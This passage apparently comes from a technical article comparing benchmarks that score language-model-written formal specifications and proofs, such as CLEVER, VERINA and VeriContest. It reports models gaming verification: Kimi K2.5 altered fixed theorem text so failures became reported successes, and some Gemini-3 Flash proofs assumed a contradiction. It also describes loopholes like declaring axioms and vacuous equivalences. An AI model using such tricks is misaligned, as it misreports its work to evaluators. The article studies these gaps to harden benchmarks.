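Comparison with a reference would not have helped, because the weak specification was itself the reference. If Tan had hidden the Cowbell Packing specification and asked the model to write its own, the postcondition `result >= 0` would have passed as equivalent. A specification that pinned down the intended answer would have passed the one-way rule but failed equivalence as too strong, so the stricter rule penalises correct specifications when the reference is weak.

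Tan filtered the data instead. Claude Opus 4.5 scored all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the benchmark for how faithfully the specification matched the description, how much of the solution it gave away, and how difficult the task was. The 1,149 tasks that passed formed a new dataset. When Tan repeated the single-attempt training on it, the average held-out reward peaked at 24.7% and fell to 9.7% by the end, but the new tasks were also harder and came from more sources.

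### Proving the code against the reference

CLEVER guards against circular proofs in the same way as VERINA. If a model writes both a program and a specification, it must prove that the program meets the reference specification. So a proof that `dropLast` meets the postcondition `res = s.pop` doesn't count.

Thakur and colleagues chose this design so that the verdict on the program wouldn't depend on the model's ability to write a specification. If the program provably meets the generated specification, and that specification is at least as strong as the reference, then the program also meets the reference, and a direct proof adds no certainty. But if the model writes a correct program and forgets a clause in its specification, or can't find the proof that connects the two specifications, a direct proof still earns the program credit.

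The reference can't stay hidden throughout, since a model needs to see a theorem in order to prove it. CLEVER has the model write its specification from the description alone and shows it the reference only at the proof stage, when it is too late to copy it.

### Giving the model a fixed specification

A simpler remedy is to give the model a specification and forbid changes to it. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 77 classical algorithms, such as sorting methods, balanced search trees and shortest paths in graphs. Experts wrote matching specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. The model supplies only the program and its proof, so no one has to compare specifications or prove them equivalent.

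The comparison then depends on the experts' specifications being correct. For some of the hardest tasks, Zhao and colleagues split the specification into clauses and proved in Lean that each clause was satisfiable by itself and that dropping it would admit unwanted behaviour. For example, if a sorting specification loses the clause that the output must be a rearrangement of the input, a program can return any sorted list. These checks would catch a redundant clause, but they could fail to reveal a missing one. They also don't rule out a conflict between clauses. For example, an output can be as long as the input or one element shorter, but it can't be both.

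A fixed specification doesn't prevent every evasion, either. In Dafny, 55.8% of Gemini-3 Flash's solutions verified, but only 40.3% also implemented the requested algorithm, according to a language model judge. Some of the rejected programs bypassed the proof, for example by assuming a contradiction. Others were correct but used a simpler algorithm than the one requested. Comparing specifications wouldn't have caught these simpler algorithms, because a postcondition about inputs and outputs doesn't determine which algorithm a program uses.

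ALGOVERI uses fixed specifications, so a model could score well on it without being able to turn a description into a specification. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), which tests this skill in Verus, found that models write specifications that omit promises about the input, reject correct outputs or accept incorrect ones, such as a rectangle that isn't the best possible. Models also succeeded less often as the underlying programming problems became harder.

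In a benchmark, the reference specification serves as an answer key, and a good score is evidence about how the model will handle requests that have no reference. VERINA's own evaluation of specifications relies on references for the same reason. Ye and colleagues object that generating a specification has little practical value when a trusted one already exists, since developers would use that one, and they are right about everyday work.

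## Requiring a proof of equivalence: the CLEVER benchmark

CLEVER applies the stricter rule from the previous section, giving a model credit for a specification only if the model also proves in Lean that the specification is equivalent to the reference. Thakur and colleagues built the benchmark from 161 of the 164 problems in HumanEval. Two of the omitted problems involve Python values that can have any type, which Lean can't represent faithfully. The third requires an MD5 checksum, for which they found no established Lean library.

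### The four steps

A specification in CLEVER is a single proposition about a program and an input. It has no separate precondition, and the prompt tells the model to write any condition on the inputs as the "if" part of an implication. The benchmark supplies the first line of the specification, which fixes the types of the inputs and the output. Without this line, the generated and reference specifications might describe functions of different types, and no theorem could compare them.

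| Step | What the model receives | What it must write |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The description and the first line of a specification | A specification |
| 2 | The description, both specifications and the equivalence theorem | A proof that the two are equivalent |
| 3 | The description, a specification, the first line of a program and some test cases | A program |
| 4 | The description, the reference, the program and the correctness theorem | A proof that the program meets the reference |

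The benchmark's Python library, *clever bench*, hides from the model whatever a step doesn't need, including the reference specification at step 1. In Thakur and colleagues' pseudocode, the model writes its program from its own specification, but their example prompt for this step shows the reference. Which specification the model sees here can't affect the equivalence check, because it has already written its own.

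The prompt omits the reference specification, but the whole benchmark has been online since early 2025, so a newer model may have been trained on the references. A model that could reproduce a reference from its training data would pass step 2 with a trivial proof.

For grading, the library puts the model's text into a new Lean file, compiles it and rejects it if `sorry` appears anywhere. These checks don't cover every way to avoid a proof. Lean lets a user declare an axiom, a statement that it accepts without proof, so a file that declares the required equivalence as an axiom compiles without any `sorry`. A model that can edit the whole file might also change the theorem. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, an audit of CLEVER by Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), reports that in early runs the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 often altered text that it was supposed to leave alone, for instance by adding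 a hypothesis to the theorem it had to prove. Some of these edits turned failures into reported successes, so the auditors added their own checks for Kimi, which looked for new axioms and compared the fixed text with the original.

The four steps share a time limit of 600 seconds per problem. The model retries its specification until one compiles, then uses the remaining time to work through the equivalence proof, the program, and the program's proof in the same way. If time runs out, the problem counts as unsolved.

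Under this procedure, the model never revises a specification once it compiles. If the specification is wrong, the model spends the rest of its time budget trying to prove a false theorem. Even when the specification is correct, proving equivalence can take much of the time. Claude 3.7, working with a proof-search agent called COPRA, took 309 seconds on average for the two equivalence proofs it found.

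### References that cannot be executed

Thakur and colleagues wanted their references to say what a program must compute without showing how. They illustrate the difficulty with the Fibonacci numbers, where each number is the sum of the previous two. A reference could state the rule directly:

```lean
match n with
| 0 => result = 0
| 1 => result = 1
| n' + 2 => result = implementation n' + implementation (n' + 1)
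```

Deleting `result =` from each line leaves a working program. The program is also easy to prove correct, since unfolding its definition in Lean gives the same three cases. A model could therefore pass steps 3 and 4 by copying.

The benchmark's actual Fibonacci reference uses a relation between two numbers instead of a formula for the second one:

```lean
inductive fibonacci_non_computable : Nat → Nat → Prop
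  | base0 : fibonacci_non_computable 0 0
  | base1 : fibonacci_non_computable 1 1
  | step : ∀ n f₁ f₂,
      fibonacci_non_computable n f₁ →
      fibonacci_non_computable (n + 1) f₂ →
      fibonacci_non_computable (n + 2) (f₁ + f₂)
```

The specification requires this relation to hold between `n` and `result`. The relation holds for 0 and 0, and for 1 and 1. If it holds for `n` and `f₁`, and for `n + 1` and `f₂`, it also holds for `n + 2` and `f₁ + f₂`. It holds only for pairs that these rules produce. For example, the rules relate 2 to 1, then 3 to 2, then 4 to 3. Lean can check such a derivation, but it can't run the relation on 4 to compute 3.

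The rules still contain the recurrence, and a capable model can read it off and write the recursive program. What the model loses is the easy proof. Suppose it specifies the result as `Nat.fib n`, using Lean's library function for Fibonacci numbers. To prove this equivalent to the reference, it needs two facts:

- The relation holds between every `n` and `Nat.fib n`. The proof is by induction on `n`, and it has to carry the claim for two neighbouring numbers at once because the last rule uses both.
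- The relation holds between `n` and no other number. Here the induction follows the rules. If `f₁` and `f₂` are the right Fibonacci numbers for `n` and `n + 1`, their sum is the right one for `n + 2`.

If the reference were `result = Nat.fib n`, the same equivalence would take one line to prove. The obstacle makes copying less useful at steps 3 and 4, but it also makes step 2 harder, even for models that understood the task. In the 2025 experiments, equivalence proofs were longer on average than correctness proofs.

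The references also took a lot of human work. Writing one took 25 minutes on average, and a second person spent another 15 minutes reviewing it, or about 107 hours for the whole benchmark. Some of the harder ones took more than an hour. One problem relies on Python's `eval`, which computes the value of an expression given as text. Lean has no such function, so Thakur and colleagues had to define the rules of arithmetic expressions themselves.

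Rewriting a simple condition to hide the program can also make the condition incorrect. Problem 72 asks whether a list is a palindrome with a sum no larger than a given limit. Under a plain reference specification, the result would be true exactly when both conditions hold, and GPT-4o could copy that condition into its program and prove the program correct almost automatically. Thakur and colleagues present a rewritten version with four implications: if the result is true, the list is a palindrome; if the result is true, the sum is within the limit; if the list isn't a palindrome, the result is false; and if the sum is too large, the result is false. GPT-4o's short proof no longer worked. But Sosso and colleagues noticed that a program that always returns false satisfies all four implications, because none of them requires the result to be true.

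### Adding two integers

Problem 53 asks for the sum of two integers, and it is the only problem that any model solved end to end in the 2025 experiments. The reference avoids the expression `x + y` by saying that subtracting both inputs from the result leaves zero. Here are the reference and a specification that a model generated, lightly reformatted:

```lean
def problem_spec (impl : Int → Int → Int) (x y : Int) : Prop :=
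  ∃ result, impl x y = result ∧ result - x - y = 0

def generated_spec (impl : Int → Int → Int) (x y : Int) : Prop :=
  impl x y = x + y
```

The symbol ∃ means "there is". According to a comment in the reference, the part before ∧ expresses that the program terminates, but this part is always true, because every function that Lean allows in such a statement has a value for every input, and `result` can be that value.

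The reference's equation is better described as one that the model has to rearrange than as non-executable, because Lean can check it for any three given integers.

The theorem to prove is that a program meets one specification on all inputs exactly when it meets the other on all inputs. This proof has the same structure as the published one, with the tactic `omega` handling the arithmetic:

```lean
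theorem spec_isomorphism :
    ∀ impl : Int → Int → Int,
      (∀ x y, problem_spec impl x y) ↔
      (∀ x y, generated_spec impl x y) := by
  intro impl
  constructor
  · intro h x y
    obtain ⟨r, hr, hs⟩ := h x y
    show impl x y = x + y
    omega
  · intro h x y
    have hg : impl x y = x + y := h x y
    show ∃ result, impl x y = result ∧ result - x - y = 0
    exact ⟨impl x y, rfl, by omega⟩
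```

The command `constructor` splits the "exactly when" into its two directions.

The proof that the reference implies the generated specification assumes that `impl` meets the reference on all inputs. Then, for any integers `x` and `y`, there is a number `r` with `impl x y = r` and `r - x - y = 0`. The second equation gives `r = x + y`, so `impl x y = x + y`, as the generated specification requires.

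In the other direction, the proof assumes that `impl x y = x + y` for all integers `x` and `y`. The reference requires a `result` that satisfies two conditions, and the proof uses `impl x y`. The first condition becomes `impl x y = impl x y`, which `rfl` proves. The second becomes `(x + y) - x - y = 0`, which follows by arithmetic.

Steps 3 and 4 are just as short. The program returns `x + y`, and substituting this into the reference gives the same arithmetic fact. A model that handles addition correctly can still fail here if it can't write the Lean proof, but neither direction of the equivalence needs induction or anything beyond rearranging an equation.

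### Specifications that no program can meet

Write R(f, x) for "program f meets the reference on input x" and G(f, x) for the same statement about the generated specification. CLEVER's theorem has the form

∀ f, (∀ x, R(f, x)) ↔ (∀ x, G(f, x)).

This compares whole program sets, so the placement of conditions on the inputs, which can mislead a component-wise test, makes no difference.

However, the theorem also holds whenever both program sets are empty. If no program meets the reference on all inputs and none meets the generated specification on all inputs, both sides of the ↔ are false for every f, and two false statements are equivalent. In Lean:

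```lean
theorem both_unsatisfiable {α β : Type}
    {R G : (α → β) → α → Prop}
    (hR : ∀ f, ¬ ∀ x, R f x) (hG : ∀ f, ¬ ∀ x, G f x) :
    ∀ f, (∀ x, R f x) ↔ (∀ x, G f x) :=
  fun f => ⟨fun h => absurd h (hR f), fun h => absurd h (hG f)⟩
```

The proof never compares R with G, so it works even if the two specifications differ on every sensible input, as long as each is impossible to satisfy for at least one input.

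One missing condition can make a reference unsatisfiable. In entry 67 of the benchmark, the program receives a text such as "5 apples and 6 oranges" and the total number of fruits in a basket, and must return the number of mangoes. If the total is 19, the answer is 8. The reference requires numbers x and y such that the text reads "x apples and y oranges" and x + y equals the total minus the result. This requirement applies to every text, not only to texts of that form. For the text "hello", no such x and y exist, whatever the program returns, so no program meets the reference.

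For this entry, the equivalence check therefore accepts only specifications that no program can meet. A model could specify that the result is both 0 and 1, and prove this equivalent to the reference. A sensible specification, which requires the right answer for well-formed texts and places no requirement on other texts, would fail because some programs meet it and none meet the reference, which makes the equivalence theorem false.

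Sosso and colleagues inspected proofs by Claude Opus 4.6 and found two such vacuous equivalences, on entries 67 and 160. Entry 160 is about evaluating arithmetic expressions, and a helper function in the benchmark gives no value for division by zero. The reference specification still requires a result for such expressions, so again no program meets it. In both cases, Claude's own specification was also impossible to meet on some input, and Lean accepted the proof of equivalence.

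These proofs count towards CLEVER's specification score, but they can't lead to end-to-end success, because step 4 requires a program that provably meets the reference, and no program can meet an unsatisfiable one. The problem would matter more in a training scheme that rewarded step 2 by itself, since the model could then be rewarded for finding unsatisfiable references.

### Comparing the specifications input by input

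One repair that Sosso and colleagues propose is to compare the specifications separately on each input:

∀ f, ∀ x, R(f, x) ↔ G(f, x).

This is at least as strict as CLEVER's theorem. If the specifications agree on every input for a given program, then the program meets one on all inputs exactly when it meets the other on all inputs.

For many specifications, the two forms differ only in the vacuous case. Suppose each specification constrains only the output for the input in question. Let r(x, y) mean that the reference accepts output y on input x, and let g(x, y) mean that the generated specification does. If some program f₀ meets at least one of the two specifications on all inputs, then CLEVER's theorem implies that r(x, y) and g(x, y) agree for all x and y.

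The proof changes a program's output on a single input, as in the earlier argument about predicate matching. By CLEVER's theorem, f₀ meets both specifications. If r(a, b) holds, changing f₀'s output on a to b gives a program that still meets the reference specification. By the theorem, this program also meets the generated specification, so g(a, b) holds. The same argument with r and g swapped shows that g(a, b) implies r(a, b).

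Both assumptions are necessary. Without f₀, there is no program to modify, and entry 67 shows what can happen then. The other assumption ensures that changing the output on a can't break a requirement about another input.

Some of CLEVER's references violate that second assumption. The reference for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n, for example, compares the program's outputs for neighbouring inputs. An example in Thakur and colleagues' prompts, about the absolute value of an integer, shows the effect most clearly. Its reference demands, among other things, that the program return the same number for x and −x, and that the two outputs add up to 2x if x is at least 0 and to −2x if x is at most 0. Together these conditions on input x amount to

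f(x) = |x| and f(−x) = |x|.

The obvious generated specification consists only of f(x) = |x|. A program that satisfies either condition on every integer computes the absolute value, so the two specifications are equivalent and CLEVER's theorem is true.

The input-by-input statement is false. A counterexample is a program that returns 7 for −3 and the absolute value for every other input. On input 3 it returns 3, so it meets the generated specification there. But it doesn't meet the reference on input 3, because the reference also checks the output for −3. An evaluator who used the input-by-input form without changing the references would reject a correct specification of absolute value.

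Benchmark authors could rewrite such references. For absolute value, it's enough to require that the result isn't negative and that its square equals the square of x. This constrains only one output at a time and still doesn't reveal the program. For the sum from 1 to n, the reference could require that twice the result equals n(n + 1), although that comes closer to a formula the model can copy.

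Comparing inputs separately would block the contradictory answer to entry 67. For the text "5 apples and 6 oranges" and a total of 19, the reference accepts 8, while a specification requiring the result to be both 0 and 1 accepts nothing. But this change wouldn't repair the reference, which accepts no output on "hello", so a sensible specification that allows any output there would still fail. And if a model's specification reused the faulty helper from entry 160, it could agree with the reference on every input, including the impossible ones, and pass.

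### Requiring a witness

The other proposed repair keeps CLEVER's theorem and adds a witness, meaning a program that provably meets the specification. Sosso and colleagues suggest a witness for each specification, but one is enough once the equivalence theorem has a proof, because a program that meets either specification then meets the other.

Requiring a witness would flag entries 67 and 160 before any model attempts them, because no witness exists for their references. The requirement also works for references that mention several outputs, so the absolute-value example needs no rewriting. When both specifications constrain only one output at a time, a witness and CLEVER's theorem together imply that the specifications agree on each input, by the argument above.

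This makes the witness the better repair for CLEVER, but it requires more proofs. According to Sosso and colleagues, the benchmark contains Lean programs for 43 of its entries and complete correctness proofs for only 4. Most entries would therefore need new witnesses, which may be out of reach for the few that depend on open mathematical conjectures.

However, the witness needn't be an efficient program, because CLEVER's theorem ranges over all Lean functions, including those that Lean can define but not run. For a specification that constrains one output at a time, it is therefore enough to prove that every input has at least one acceptable output, which is sometimes much easier than writing and verifying the program. An attempt to prove this for entry 67 would have failed on malformed text.

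A witness shows that a reference specification is satisfiable, which rules out specifications that are too strong for any program to meet, but not ones that are too weak. The four implications in problem 72 are too weak, yet the program that always returns false is an easy witness for them.

### Results in 2025

Thakur and colleagues tested four models with one or two worked examples in the prompt ("few-shot" in the table). For two of the models, they also used COPRA to search for the proofs.

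| Model | Proofs | Specifications that compiled | Specifications proved equivalent | Programs proved correct | Solved end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Few-shot | 84% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| o4-mini | Few-shot | 83% | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 | Few-shot | 87% | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Few-shot | 71% | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | COPRA | 76% | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 | COPRA | 81% | 2 | 14 | 1 |

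The last three columns count problems out of 161. No configuration proved more than 3 specifications equivalent or more than 14 programs correct, and the only problem any configuration solved end to end was problem 53. Most configurations proved more programs correct than specifications equivalent, so Thakur and colleagues must have scored the later steps even on problems where the equivalence proof had failed.

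Models rarely achieved both kinds of success on the same problem. Thakur and colleagues found that when the equivalence proof was manageable, the correctness proof was often especially hard, and vice versa. COPRA raised the number of programs Claude 3.7 proved correct from 3 to 14, but the number of specifications it proved equivalent only from 1 to 2.

These figures are weak evidence of how well the models understood the tasks. Between 71% and 87% of the specifications compiled, but a specification can compile and still be wrong. When a model produced no equivalence proof, the specification might have been wrong, the reference might have been wrong, or the model might have failed to find a proof within the budget. The 2025 scores don't separate these cases.

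Later entries on the benchmark's own leaderboard, Trishul Lab's *CLEVER Leaderboard*, solved no more problems end to end under the same time limit. The open-weight model GPT OSS 20b, for example, proved 8 programs correct using COPRA but also solved only problem 53 end to end. Sosso and colleagues report that in 2026, agents with Lean's feedback and much longer time limits solved up to 59 of the 161 problems end to end.

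## Proof first, tests second: the VERINA benchmark

In CLEVER, a correct specification earns nothing if the model can't prove it equivalent to the reference. VERINA falls back on tests. For each of the four implications that relate the generated specification to the reference, its evaluator works through up to three stages:

1. A language model tries to prove the implication in Lean, for all inputs and outputs.
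2. If it finds no proof, Lean evaluates the implication on the task's stored test cases.
3. If Lean can't decide a test case, property-based testing tries many values for the variables that are still open.

The evaluator then repeats the procedure for the negation of the implication. If one run ends without a result, the evaluator uses the result of the other.

### What each test can refute

A positive test in VERINA consists of a valid input and a right output. A negative test contains either an input that the reference precondition excludes or a valid input with a wrong output. The tests for `removeElement` include these five, all with the array [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]:

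| Index | Output | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | [1, 2, 4, 5] | Positive |
| 5 | none | Negative, invalid input |
| 2 | [1, 2, 4] | Negative, wrong output |
| 2 | [2, 2, 4, 5] | Negative, wrong output |
| 2 | [1, 2, 4, 4] | Negative, wrong output |

An implication is false only if its condition is true and its conclusion is false, so each kind of test can refute only some of the implications. Take P ∧ Q' → Q, which fails if the generated postcondition accepts a wrong output. On a positive test Q is true, so the implication holds whatever Q' requires. On a negative test with a wrong output, P is true and Q is false, so the implication holds only if Q' rejects the output. The reverse implication, P ∧ Q → Q', has a true condition only on positive tests, and there Q' must accept the output. The same reasoning works for preconditions:

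| Implication | Tests that can refute it | What the generated specification must do |
|---|---|---|
| P → P' | Positive | Accept the input |
| P' → P | Negative, invalid input | Reject the input |
| P ∧ Q' → Q | Negative, wrong output | Reject the output |
| P ∧ Q → Q' | Positive | Accept the output |

The evaluator doesn't have to evaluate the reference during testing, because each test's label already gives the truth values of P and Q. This shortcut is safe because Ye and colleagues checked that every reference accepts its positive tests and rejects its negative ones.

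Here are two such checks for the weak postcondition that fixes only the length of the output:

```lean
attribute [reducible] removeElement_weak

#guard decide (removeElement_weak #[1, 2, 3, 4, 5] 2 #[1, 2, 4, 5])
#guard decide (¬ removeElement_weak #[1, 2, 3, 4, 5] 2 #[1, 2, 3, 5])
```

The first line lets Lean expand the definition. The first check succeeds because the right output has four elements. The second fails because the wrong output, [1, 2, 3, 5], also has four elements. This wrong output comes from Ye and colleagues' sample evaluation code, and a program that removed the element at index 3 instead of index 2 would return it. With positive tests alone, both the weak postcondition and `True` would have passed.

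Negative tests have to be good to catch weak specifications. Ye and colleagues derived at least three from each positive test by changing it, unless the output was a Boolean, which leaves only one wrong answer. The tests for `removeElement` fit this pattern. Changing the index from 2 to 5 makes the input invalid, dropping the last element of the right output gives [1, 2, 4], and changing a single number gives the other two wrong outputs. The median task has 5 positive and 12 negative tests. The positive tests run every line of the reference code, but that doesn't mean the negative tests cover every way a postcondition can be too weak.

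A single test can still expose a subtle mistake. In a task about adding two numbers, each given as a list of digits in reverse order, o4-mini did not forbid leading zeros. A negative test with the output [2, 1, 0], which stands for 012, revealed this. Another task is to find the smallest single-digit prime factor of a number, or return 0 if there is none or the number is 0. o4-mini's postcondition did not handle that last case correctly. For the input 0, it rejected the right output, 0, and accepted 2, which made it both unsound and incomplete in VERINA's sense.

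### Test cases that Lean can't decide

For VERINA's own `removeElement` postcondition, Lean can decide every test, since a given array has only finitely many positions to check. Some other correct postconditions can't be checked this way. Suppose a model adds the clause that, for every integer v, the output contains v at most as often as the input does. Even with both arrays fixed, v can be any of infinitely many integers, so the evaluator uses a Lean tactic called `plausible`, which generates up to 1,000 values and looks for a counterexample. For the wrong output [2, 2, 4, 5], v = 2 is a counterexample because the input contains only one 2.

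Checking the negation helps with claims that something exists. A model could specify `removeElement` by requiring that inserting some integer v into the output at position k gives back the input. For k = 2 and the correct output [1, 2, 4, 5], v = 3 works. A search for counterexamples can't confirm that such a v exists, but it can refute the negation, that no v works, by finding v = 3.

Neither proof nor testing works for some postconditions. For the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list, o4-mini wrote a postcondition that quantifies over all lists of integers. Random lists are unlikely to be informative, and the evaluator reached no verdict.

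### What the verdicts guarantee

The evaluator can reach four verdicts on an implication:

- **Holds.** The prover found a proof that Lean accepts, so the implication is true for every input and output.
- **Might hold.** There is no proof, but every test passed.
- **Does not hold.** The evaluator found a counterexample. One is enough, so this verdict is as definite as a proof.
- **Unknown.** There is no proof, and Lean could neither decide nor adequately sample at least one of the tests.

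A "might hold" result can be wrong. Suppose a model copies VERINA's three clauses for `removeElement` but restricts the last one to positions below 10. For an array of 20 elements and index 2, the postcondition then accepts any numbers from position 10 onwards. Tests with five-element arrays can't detect this error. More property-based testing wouldn't help either, because it fills in the variables that a test leaves open and doesn't generate new arrays.

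In the main score, a specification passes only if all four implications are shown to hold. Ye and colleagues count "unknown" as a failure and draw an error bar to show what the score would be if every unknown implication were true.

### How much proofs and tests settled

The proof stage contributed very little in 2025. Ye and colleagues took specifications written by o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and had each model try to prove both sets sound and complete:

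| Result | Specifications by o4-mini | Specifications by Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 51.0% | 41.6% |
| Proved by o4-mini | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Proved by Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.6% | 2.6% |

Under a rule like CLEVER's, o4-mini's score would have fallen from 51.0% to 3.7%, even with the better of the two provers.

To tell whether that difference reflects weak provers or lenient tests, we need to look at the specifications that passed the tests without a proof. Every specification with a proof also passed the tests, but that group is small and probably easy. Ye and colleagues therefore inspected 20 randomly chosen disagreements by hand and found that the tests were right each time.

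This is good evidence that the provers were the main problem. If half of the unproved specifications had been wrong, a clean sample of 20 would have been close to impossible. It is much weaker evidence that the tests are nearly perfect. If they wrongly accepted 5% of these specifications, about 36% of such samples would still contain no error, and at 14%, about one in twenty would. The sample also came only from specifications that had passed, so it doesn't show how often the evaluator fails to recognise a correct one. And the models that wrote these specifications weren't rewarded for passing the tests, whereas a model that is rewarded for passing them may learn to exploit their gaps.

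For o4-mini, Ye and colleagues also broke the results down by verdict, with 1,000 generated instances per property-based test:

| Result | Share of specifications |
|---|---|
| Proved | 3.7% |
| Might hold, decided on the stored tests | 38.7% |
| Might hold, after property-based testing | 5.7% |
| Refuted by a counterexample | 21.3% |
| Unknown | 7.2% |
| Did not compile | 24.1% |

The published figures add up to slightly more than 100%. Most of the verdicts come from the stored tests, and more specifications failed to compile than failed on a counterexample. Raising the number of instances from 10 to 1,000 reduced the unknown share from 10.5% to 7.2%, but going to 2,000 brought no further reduction. The remaining unknown cases need a proof or a different kind of test.

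Unknown verdicts are more common for postconditions, and they affect some models more than others. When Ye and colleagues tested whether postconditions accept all correct outputs, the evaluator returned "unknown" for 0.9% of GPT-4o-mini's attempts and 21.3% of Claude Opus 4.0's. On the harder tasks, adapted from students' coursework, Claude Opus 4.0's figure was 29.9%. Stronger models often write more complicated logic, which is harder to test. Because an unknown verdict counts as a failure, the main score probably understates these models' ability.

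An evaluator that reports these cases as plain failures can be badly misleading. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran four specification-writing set-ups, all based on GPT-5.6 Sol, on VERINA's tasks. Their test evaluator recorded 469 attempts as not passing. Of these, 357 involved errors in the evaluation software, and for the other 112 there wasn't enough evidence to confirm that the specification was faulty.

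One affected task is to produce a list in ascending order without duplicates. The model's specification correctly required the output to contain no duplicates, be strictly ascending and have the same members as the input. It scored zero on all 5 positive and all 15 negative tests because Lean couldn't decide the test statements. Many of the errors arose when Nair and colleagues converted specifications from one format to another, so we can't infer much about VERINA's published scores from the number of errors. But the errors do show why "unknown" needs to be a separate verdict.

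### Scores since 2025

OpenAI's o3 did best of the ten general-purpose models in the VERINA paper. In 2025, it wrote sound and complete specifications in 52.3% of single attempts without feedback.

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, report newer scores from the same evaluator. In single attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 59.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 50.7%. With a procedure called VeriSpecGen, they scored 86.6% and 72.0%, respectively.

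VeriSpecGen has the model split the description into separate requirements and write tests for each one. When a specification fails a test, the model is given the requirement that the test belongs to and repairs the corresponding clause, for up to 25 rounds. It is never given VERINA's own tests. Splitting up the requirements matters a lot. When Claude Opus 4.5 revised its specifications using tests alone, it reached only 73.8%. Some of the gain over single attempts may also come from repairing specifications that don't compile.

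### Why generate a specification that already exists?

Ye and colleagues object to CLEVER on the grounds that nobody needs a second specification where a trusted one exists. The same objection would rule out VERINA and most other programming benchmarks, since their creators usually have a working solution to every problem. CLEVER and VERINA differ in what happens when a proof attempt fails, which has no bearing on whether a reference should exist.

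Both benchmarks measure a skill meant for tasks without a reference specification. VeriSpecGen, for example, writes a specification from only the description and the types of the inputs and outputs. It finds the expected outputs for its tests by running a program that a language model wrote, and VERINA's reference matters only for the final score. A fairer concern about both benchmarks is that their scores may not predict success on real software, since their tasks are mostly short, self-contained functions.

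### Scoring with tests alone

An evaluator can also do without a reference specification. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, scored Dafny specifications using only pairs of inputs and expected outputs, partly because an equivalence check fails both a useless specification and a strong one that misses a detail.

Lahiri tests a Dafny specification by replacing the method body with code that fixes the input and returns a chosen output. Dafny then tries to verify the postcondition for that one case. A good specification should verify with every expected output and fail with altered ones. Lahiri generates up to five altered outputs per test, and the share that fail verification is the specification's completeness score. Completeness in Lahiri's sense corresponds to soundness of the postcondition in VERINA.

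In one task, a method has to return the elements that two arrays share. For [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], a correct answer is [4, 5]. GPT-4's specification required every element of the result to occur in both arrays, and forbade duplicates. Human reviewers had labelled it strong, but it also accepts [4] or [5], because it doesn't require the result to contain all the shared elements. The specification scored 0.6. It can be fixed by changing the first condition to say that an element is in the result if and only if it occurs in both arrays.

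The method's weakness is that it counts every failed verification as a rejection, even though the solver may have missed a proof. Lahiri argues that a missed proof is unlikely because the method tries altered outputs only after Dafny has verified all the expected ones, and the two problems differ in just one value. VERINA does not rely on this argument because it tests the negation separately.

Some correct specifications also fail to verify. To confirm that 97 is prime, for instance, the solver may have to test every smaller number. Lahiri's prototype checked 64 of 153 specifications, although many of the others failed only because it couldn't read the Dafny files properly.

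### Proofs for preconditions, tests for postconditions

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,006 competitive-programming problems in Rust, with specifications for the Verus verifier. Unlike VERINA, it uses proof only to compare preconditions, which are usually simple limits on the input. It compares postconditions by testing, because Xie and colleagues judged that language models couldn't reliably prove them equivalent.

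For preconditions, GPT-5.5 writes proofs of P → P' and P' → P, with up to five rounds of repair, and Verus checks them. For postconditions, a tool called Post2Exe turns the generated condition into a Rust program, which then runs on positive and negative tests. If the proof or the conversion fails, human experts compare the specification with the reference. This avoids "unknown" verdicts, but it takes expert time and would be impractical in a training run that has to score specifications automatically. (VeriContest uses "sound" and "complete" the other way round from VERINA.)

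VeriContest has far more tests than VERINA, with medians of 268.5 positive and 2,610 negative tests per problem. Many of the wrong outputs come from faulty programs. A language model writes five subtly broken versions of the correct solution, and Xie and colleagues keep those that pass some but not all of the positive tests. A second tool makes small changes to the code, such as swapping an operator. They alter outputs directly only after these steps, to fill up the set. Because outputs from a program with a plausible bug tend to be right in most respects, they are more likely than randomly changed outputs to expose a missing clause.

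Xie and colleagues also ran the negative tests on their own reference specifications. Post2Exe could convert 854 of the 1,006 postconditions, and 60 of these accepted wrong outputs in the tests, even though experts had already reviewed them. One task asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted array, and its postcondition accepted the positions −9 and −8. However, conversion fails on 18.0% of the hard LeetCode problems, compared with 5.3% of the easy ones, so the most complex specifications are the least likely to be testable this way.

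GPT-5.5 wrote correct specifications for 57.16% of the problems, and the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.7, did so for 27.24%. GPT-5.5 wrote correct programs for 97.51% of the same problems from the description alone, so it evidently understood most of the tasks that it failed to specify.

The case for testing postconditions instead of proving them equivalent has weakened since then. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated VeriContest's programs and specifications into Lean, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems at a median cost of $1.20 each. These theorems state that code meets its specification, so the result doesn't measure how often a current model could prove two specifications equivalent. But VERINA's figure of under 4% came from much weaker provers, and a current one would probably settle far more of VERINA's implications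 before any testing was needed.

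## Rewarding specifications that are at least as strong as a reference

A training run has to score thousands of specifications without human help. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) presents a template that lets Dafny compare two specifications automatically. In its check, GPT-4 writes a new specification from a program's description, and Dafny compares it with the original.

The template turns each precondition and postcondition into a predicate, a named statement that is true or false for given values. It then adds two lemmas, shown here in a slightly simplified form with new names:

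```dafny
lemma SamePre(a: array<int>)
  ensures OldPre(a) <==> NewPre(a)
{ }

lemma SamePost(a: array<int>, m: int)
  requires OldPre(a) && NewPre(a)
  ensures OldPost(a, m) <==> NewPost(a, m)
{ }
```

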